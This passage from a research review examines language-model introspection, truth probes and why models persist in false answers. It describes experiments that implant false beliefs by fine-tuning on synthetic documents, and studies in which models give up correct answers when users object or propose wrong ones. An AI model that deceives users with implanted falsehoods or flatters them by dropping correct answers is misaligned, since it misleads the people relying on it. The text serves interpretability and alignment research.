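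Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. In one, Ji-An and colleagues projected activations onto a direction and split the scores into two groups. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could learn these labels from examples. But when the direction was the one of greatest variance, linear probes that saw only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels as well or better, so the model could have learned them from the text alone, without access to its activations. When the labels came from a probe fitted to shuffled data, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. Failing on such an arbitrary direction doesn't show that a model lacks access to more meaningful ones.

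### Causal bypass

An edit can also change a report without the model reading the state, which is called causal bypass. In the "love" example, the injection makes the model say "love", which happens to describe accurately what the researcher injected. Macar and colleagues cite Morris and Plunkett, who formalised the problem and consider detection the best existing test against it, because a direction for "bread" has no obvious link to the idea of having been injected.

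Training a model to report on itself can create another kind of bypass. Suppose researchers train a model to report how strongly its activations encode anger, and every angry training text contains exclamation marks. The model could learn to count exclamation marks instead. Its reports would be accurate on similar text but wouldn't change if someone edited the anger feature. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning leads to bypass. They then altered the internal values during training and rewarded reports of the altered values. The resulting models were more accurate, particularly on data unlike their training data.

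A grounded report may also be too unspecific to use. *Don't Ask* (2026) examined models that rate their own states with a number. Steering along emotional directions moved the ratings as expected, so the ratings depend on something internal. But they were not specific to the state named in the question, and asking the question changed the states. At best, such a rating seems to describe the model's state while it is answering, rather than the state before the question, which the researcher wanted to measure.

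Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tried to recognise grounded reports without injecting anything. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 invented characters, each with hidden weights for features such as price and noise, but did not train it to state those weights. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with the implied ones. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

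They then added a small trainable component for one new character at a time to both the early and the late version. For each component, they measured which parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The cosine similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. If the reports drew on the preferences that drive the choices, we would expect both tasks to use the same parts. But every accurate model was built on the late version and every inaccurate one on the early version, so longer training may explain the difference. The reports were also about characters' preferences, such as what Gregor Samsa wants in a washing machine, which is quite different from a model describing itself.

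### The same model with and without a chat template

Formatting also changes what a model says about itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight chat models with up to 9 billion parameters questions such as what it feels like to be them. With the chat template, 53% of replies contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", and 1% claimed experiences. Without it, disclaimers fell to 36% and claims of experience rose to 15%. Both changes occurred in all eight models.

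In three of the models, Maczan fitted a difference-of-means direction for disclaimers and steered along it at a middle layer. The table shows the share of replies with disclaimers.

| Model | No template | No template, direction added | Template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
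| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Adding the disclaimer direction restored disclaimers to at least the level the template produces. A random direction of the same length had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen it cut disclaimers by 25 points, compared with 10 points from subtracting the disclaimer direction, so the Qwen subtraction result is uninformative. The increases from adding the disclaimer direction are harder to dismiss, since the random direction reduced disclaimers in Qwen.

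Maczan sensibly infers that researchers shouldn't take either kind of statement literally. The experiment shows that a model's denial of feelings can depend on a few formatting tokens, and nobody has plausibly explained how those tokens would remove the feelings. But it doesn't show that the statements are ungrounded. The template also changes a model's activations, as the self-index shows, so a grounded report might change too. The disclaimers also complicate injection experiments, because a model trained to deny having an inner life could answer "No" because of that training, whether or not it detected anything.

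### A truth probe on "I" statements

A truth probe may not be a reliable check on a model's statements about itself. Suppose a probe fitted to facts about cities gives "I am a language model and have no feelings" a high score. If the model's truth direction formed as in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, frequent repetition of the disclaimer in the model's training text could produce that score whether or not the disclaimer is true.

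Lindsey notes that models can also misdescribe how they do calculations. A model that says it carried the one may be giving the textbook account of addition, and a probe could score that account as true even though the model used a different method.

Concept injection offers a better test because the researcher knows whether the statement is true. Researchers could supply two replies on each trial, "I detect an injected thought" and "I don't detect an injected thought", and score both with a frozen probe. The injected direction may overlap with the probe's direction and raise every score, which would be causal bypass in the measurement. To cancel a shift common to both scores, researchers could use a margin like Lampinen and colleagues', subtracting the score of "I don't detect" from that of "I detect". A margin that rises on injected trials would be evidence that the probe's reading of the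 statement depends on the state. The margin should rise less on gaslight trials and for the claim that another model has an injected thought. The most interesting result would be a positive margin when the model's own answer is no, because the probe would have picked up a detection missing from that answer.

A positive result would apply only to injected thoughts. It wouldn't validate the probe on "I feel calm", because nobody has labelled examples of a model that feels calm and one that doesn't. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition covers only claims that people can check. Another reason for caution is that Gemma's conversation about its own consciousness reversed a probe's ranking of answers on that subject, even though the model's weights didn't change. A truth probe might show that a model's statement about itself conflicts with what its activations mark as true, but the activations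 could also be wrong about the model, and for feelings there is currently no way to check.

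## Why false answers persist

Suppose a model says that the capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty, which stopped being true in 1997, and repeats this when the user asks again. A false answer that a model keeps giving after a second question or an objection is a persistent false output. The output alone gives little hint of the cause, so a truth probe could be useful here.

There are at least four possible reasons why a model might keep naming Almaty, rather than Astana, as the capital of Kazakhstan. It may have learned the falsehood from text that asserts it. It may encode the right answer but output another. It may recognise the name "Kazakhstan", lack the fact, and guess instead of declining to answer. Or it may repeat its first answer because that answer is now part of the conversation. If a probe read the model's best estimate, each explanation would predict a different pair of scores for "Almaty"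 and "Astana".

| Explanation | Probe in a new conversation | Probe after the model has said "Almaty" |
|---|---|---|
| Learned falsehood | "Almaty" scores higher | "Almaty" scores higher |
| Hidden right answer | "Astana" scores higher | "Astana" scores higher |
| Familiar name, missing fact | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Held by the earlier answer | No clear difference, or "Astana" scores higher | "Almaty" scores higher |

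The explanations can combine. For example, a model could guess because it lacks the fact and then stick to its guess because the guess is in the conversation.

### Models trained on false documents

Researchers can deliberately teach a model falsehoods and then test probes on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write articles, textbooks and other documents that treat a false claim as established. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 claims this way, one per model, ranging from plausible reports of recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

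The trained models used most of these claims in tasks that didn't mention them. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and its tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models also usually kept the claims after a prompt told them that they had been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In four-turn debates, they often tried to convince the opposing model that it was wrong. In a test on Qwen3-32B, extra reasoning of up to about 1,200 tokens didn't consistently help the model reject the false claims.

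Training on the least plausible claims had less robust effects. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. For most of them, the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, as expected if the model had learned the falsehood. But the probe did the same when the researchers only asserted the claim in a system prompt, and models prompted this way often abandoned the claim under pressure. The probe's result therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned a falsehood or has only been told to accept it in its prompt.

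Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one model and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but misclassified all of those about events after the model's training data ends and three of the five about somewhat earlier events.

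They describe the exceptions as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. This is too strong, because the probe's failure shows only that a direction learned from the other 59 subjects doesn't transfer to these claims. They also point out that when the probe does separate a false claim from genuine knowledge, this doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claim. The probe seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement sounds, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

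In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fitted a probe to the original Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, before any training on false claims. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on four sets of about 12,000 documents. Each set gave a different account of what most people use AI assistants for: helping others, exploiting others, advancing themselves, or just completing tasks. Applied unchanged to each copy, the probe scored the account that copy was trained on as more true than the other three.

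The effect also held when Kumar and colleagues negated the claims, which changes their truth but hardly changes their wording. The probe is therefore less likely to be detecting only familiar wording. The claims are an unusual test of truth, since people's main motive for using AI is not a settled fact like the location of a city. But the experiment shows that training on documents can move claims along a truth direction that existed before the training.

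So models can learn falsehoods that resist challenge and that a probe classifies as true. This doesn't establish how many ordinary errors arise the same way, because researchers deliberately trained these falsehoods into the models, using thousands of documents written to support them. Common misconceptions are the most likely natural examples, because Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model would encode as true whatever pairings appear most often in its training text.

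### Right answers that the model rarely gives

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a model can encode a right answer and output a wrong one. The researchers probed four Mistral and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters as the models answered questions in their own words. The probes worked much better when they read the activations at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a probe at the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the end of the reply. The best method based on the model's output probabilities scored 0.75.

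They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "Astana", 4 times, "Almaty" 24 times and "Shymkent" twice. A majority vote gives "Almaty", and a random pick is right 13% of the time. A probe that scores "Astana" highest selects the correct answer even though the model rarely gives it.

Using a probe to choose among Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions. The gains were largest where the right answer was rare, where a right and a wrong answer were about equally common, or where the model gave many different answers. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode which answer is right and still generate a wrong one.

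The method is limited for persistent errors because the probe can only select from answers the model produces. If "Astana" never appears in 30 attempts, the probe has no correct answer to select. A better test for these questions would supply the correct answer and have the probe score it alongside the model's own answers.

Another result from Orgad and colleagues suggests that the most persistent errors are also the hardest to recognise. They trained probes to predict how a model would behave over the 30 samples. The probes identified questions with many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. This would be expected if some of these errors are learned falsehoods, because those should look much like facts. But the test compared each group of questions with all the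 others, so repeated errors may have resembled other kinds of error rather than facts.

### Disagreement without a hidden answer

A probe can also be more accurate than a model's own answers when nothing is hidden. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three sets of questions with two possible answers. The results for GPT-J were as follows.

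| Questions | Asking the model | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to calibration. A well-calibrated predictor is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. The probes were close to this, whereas the models' own answers were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. Poor calibration can reduce accuracy as well as distort confidence. For example, a model that is biased towards "yes" will output "yes" even when its information slightly favours "no". A probe trained on labelled answers can correct for that bias without finding any better information.

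One study sorted the disagreements between model and probe by how confident each was. A model that suppresses a right answer should produce cases where it is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. These were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. More often, one of the two was unsure, or each was better on different questions. This is why averaging their predictions helped so much on SciQ.

CREAK did contain a significant number of confident contradictions. But GPT-J's own answers there were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues used only one prompt wording, which they suspect was poor. GPT-J may have struggled with the question's format rather than the facts. The probe also had the advantage of many labelled examples. When GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on similar examples, its own answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe was 1.7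 points ahead on BoolQ.

Both models are far smaller and older than current chat models, so the proportions may have changed. The objection still applies to any comparison between a labelled probe and an unaided model. Orgad and colleagues' resampling experiment is harder to explain as a general bias in the model's answers, because the probe had to choose among several answers to the same question. But they had trained the probe on right and wrong answers to the same kind of question. Such probes seldom did better than the model's output probabilities when tested on tasks different from those they were trained on.

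If a model's answers to the same question vary, a reasonable explanation for the wrong ones is that the model represents the right answer internally but doesn't output it. There is much less evidence for this explanation when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Familiar names and missing facts

A model may also give a false answer because nothing stops it from guessing. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2 that respond to whether the name of a basketball player, film, city or song is familiar. A name counted as known if the model could give at least two facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

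Ferrando and colleagues then edited these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while asking 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one case led it to invent a birth date for a made-up athlete, Wilson Brown.

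The pushes were about twice the length of the activation, well outside the normal range, so the removal is better evidence that the model relies on the "unknown" feature. The features also affect how the model looks up facts. Some attention heads copy facts from a name to the place where the model answers, and they attend more to familiar names. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature over a familiar name, these heads attended less to that name.

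However, a name can be familiar to a model even when the model can't recall a particular fact about it. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that for 1,865 of 3,669 names, Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one fact and missed at least one other. A feature for familiar names would be active in both cases, so it could not signal that a fact was missing.

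They therefore trained a probe on individual facts, using the activation just before the answer. Its AUROC was about 0.90 in both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, but the labels made the task easier than it sounds. A fact counted as known if the right tokens were mostly among the model's 500 most likely predictions, and as forgotten if they were mostly in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. The probe never had to classify the facts in between, and the model could still give a wrong answer to a question about a "known" fact.

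Ferrando and colleagues had less success predicting errors. They excluded refusals and looked for features in a Gemma 2B chat model whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature was active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. A model can therefore give a wrong answer even when its activations contain some sign of the error.

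Recognising the name would explain why a model answers a question it should decline, but not why it would give "Almaty" rather than another city, or keep that answer after an objection.

### Asking again, objecting and naming an answer

Tran, whose frozen probe gave higher scores when Qwen2.5-7B repeated its mistakes, studied these mistakes in more detail than the other work above. The model first answered 200 trivia questions and got 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation with different messages, to separate the effect of objecting from the effect of naming an answer. The table shows how many answers changed.

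| The user's second message | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 | Right answers lost, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without naming an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Names a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Naming an answer made most of the difference. Objecting alone mainly destroyed right answers. (Tran classes at least 80% of the 15 right answers "lost" when the user objected and named the right one as scoring errors, not real losses.)

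Repeating the question once corrected none of the 81 errors. Continuing to repeat it had corrected two by the fifth turn and three by the tenth. Asking only the original question in a fresh chat corrected none, and neither did an invitation to reply "ABSTAIN" if unsure. Naming the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

Tran fixed the method in advance, then repeated the experiment on more questions and other models. The table shows the share of surviving errors that one more message corrected.

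| Model | Errors | Asking again | Fresh chat | "I don't know" message | Naming the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original questions | 81 | 1% | 0% | 6% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more questions | 230 | 3% | 5% | 3% | 92% |
| Llama-3-8B | 160 | 1% | 0% | 9% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 139 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 92% |

Before running these tests, Tran decided that a correction rate of 15% when no answer was named would count against the pattern. Every such rate was below 15% under the planned scoring, though with other labels Llama reached exactly 15% after the "I don't know" message. The 72% for Mistral is too high because the automatic scoring counted replies that mentioned the right answer but rejected it. When another model read and scored the replies, the figure was 55%.

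Evidence from documents worked in much the same way. Tran gave the models one retrieved sentence about each question. Sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, while sentences without it corrected 2% to 12%. Sentences without the answer also cut accuracy to between 30% and 78% on questions the models had been getting right.

Qwen2.5-7B seems to accept what the user says almost regardless of whether it is true. In the first table, when the user named an answer without objecting, the model adopted the right one on 70% of the questions it had got wrong, and a wrong one on about 65% of those it had got right. This makes it doubtful that the successful corrections merely reminded the model of answers it already had. A fairer comparison would offer right and wrong answers to the same questions, all of them ones that the model had initially got wrong.

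### What rose when the model repeated itself

Tran's frozen probe read the last layer's activations, averaged over the answer. When Qwen2.5-7B repeated its errors after being asked again, the probe's estimated probability that the answer was correct rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer, and fell when the user talked the model out of a right one. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth.

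These first results came from questions the probe had seen in training. On new questions, the score also rose in Qwen2.5-7B and, less strongly, in Llama-3-8B, but not in four other models. After the question was asked again, the score fell in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, and the change in Qwen2-7B was too small to distinguish from zero.

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the rise may have little to do with holding on to an answer. The published averages imply that scores for initially correct answers barely changed after the re-ask, but on the training questions these scores were near the maximum and had little room to rise. The probe may therefore be responding partly to the answer being a second, shorter one. Tran planned to test this by having the model reread the answers without the conversation, but the rerun didn't reproduce the original activations closely enough to be useful.

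In the three models where Tran tested it, the probe's score did not predict which errors would persist after the user named the right answer. Its AUROC was 0.39, 0.49 and 0.62, all compatible with chance. The score should have predicted these errors if a high score marked an answer that the model tends to keep. Tran did no steering or patching, so there is no evidence that what the probe measures affects the answer.

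### What the fresh chat rules out

The model almost never answered correctly in a fresh chat, which is the most direct evidence against the idea that its earlier answer causes it to repeat the error. If that were the cause, removing the conversation should have let it answer correctly. The errors also began in the first reply, before the conversation contained any earlier answer.

But Tran's models always chose the most probable next token, so asking the same question in a fresh chat largely repeats the first turn and almost guarantees the same error. Suppose a model gives "Almaty" a probability of 0.6 in a new conversation and 0.95 once it has said it. It will output "Almaty" both times, so the output won't show that the earlier answer raised the probability. The result shows that the conversation isn't needed to produce these errors, but not that it has no effect on them.

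To test whether a false answer makes a model more likely to repeat the error, one could sample several answers to the same question in fresh chats and several more after the model has given the false answer. If the right answer appeared less often in the second set, the earlier answer would be contributing to the error. The test seems worth trying because, in Orgad and colleagues' samples, the right answer occasionally appeared on some questions when the model started afresh.

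The objections provide better evidence against the idea that a model's earlier answers strongly influence its later ones. When the user objected without naming an answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers.

When offered the option to abstain, Qwen2.5-7B took it on 94% of its persistent errors. That rate would be surprising if most of these errors were falsehoods it had learned as firmly as facts, so many may be guesses that it repeats because nothing in the conversation favours another answer. But abstaining is only weak evidence of uncertainty, because the model also abstained on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times and would have withheld about as many right answers as wrong ones.

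### Does it matter whose answer it is?

An answer might become harder to change once a model has given it. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, a false statement makes the next true one less probable, and in Gemma a long conversation reversed a probe's ranking of the answers that the assistant had been defending. Some models also mark assistant messages with a self-index, which might make them treat an earlier answer as a commitment. None of the experiments described so far tests this, because none of them changes only who gave the answer.

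*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) comes closer. It presents a wrong answer or reasoning step either as the model's own output or in a user's message, and grades whether the model reaches the right answer. This comparison can show whether models treat the two sources differently. It can't by itself show that a mark of ownership causes any difference, because continuing one's own reply and checking someone else's are different tasks.

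Models sometimes correct mistakes in their own reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors into models' mathematical reasoning, and every model tested recovered at least some of the time. Some wrote "Wait a minute" and checked their work. But a model can check arithmetic against the problem it was given, while a question about the capital of Kazakhstan contains nothing to check the answer against.

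Tran also found that Qwen2.5-7B readily adopted wrong answers from the user, which suggests that a wrong answer can influence the model even if the model didn't produce it. Moving the same answer from the assistant's message to the user's would be a poor way to test this, because the model might defer to the user.

A better test would leave the wrong answer in the assistant's message and remove only the self-index. Researchers could use questions that the model answers correctly in a new conversation, insert "Almaty" as its earlier reply, and ask again. They would measure the probability of "Astana" with and without the index. If answers persist because the model treats them as its own, removing the index should raise that probability, while an edit of the same size that swaps user and system values should not. The test would also require a model that uses its index for more than identifying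 who wrote a message. Based on Li and colleagues' game, gpt-oss-20b is the most promising candidate.
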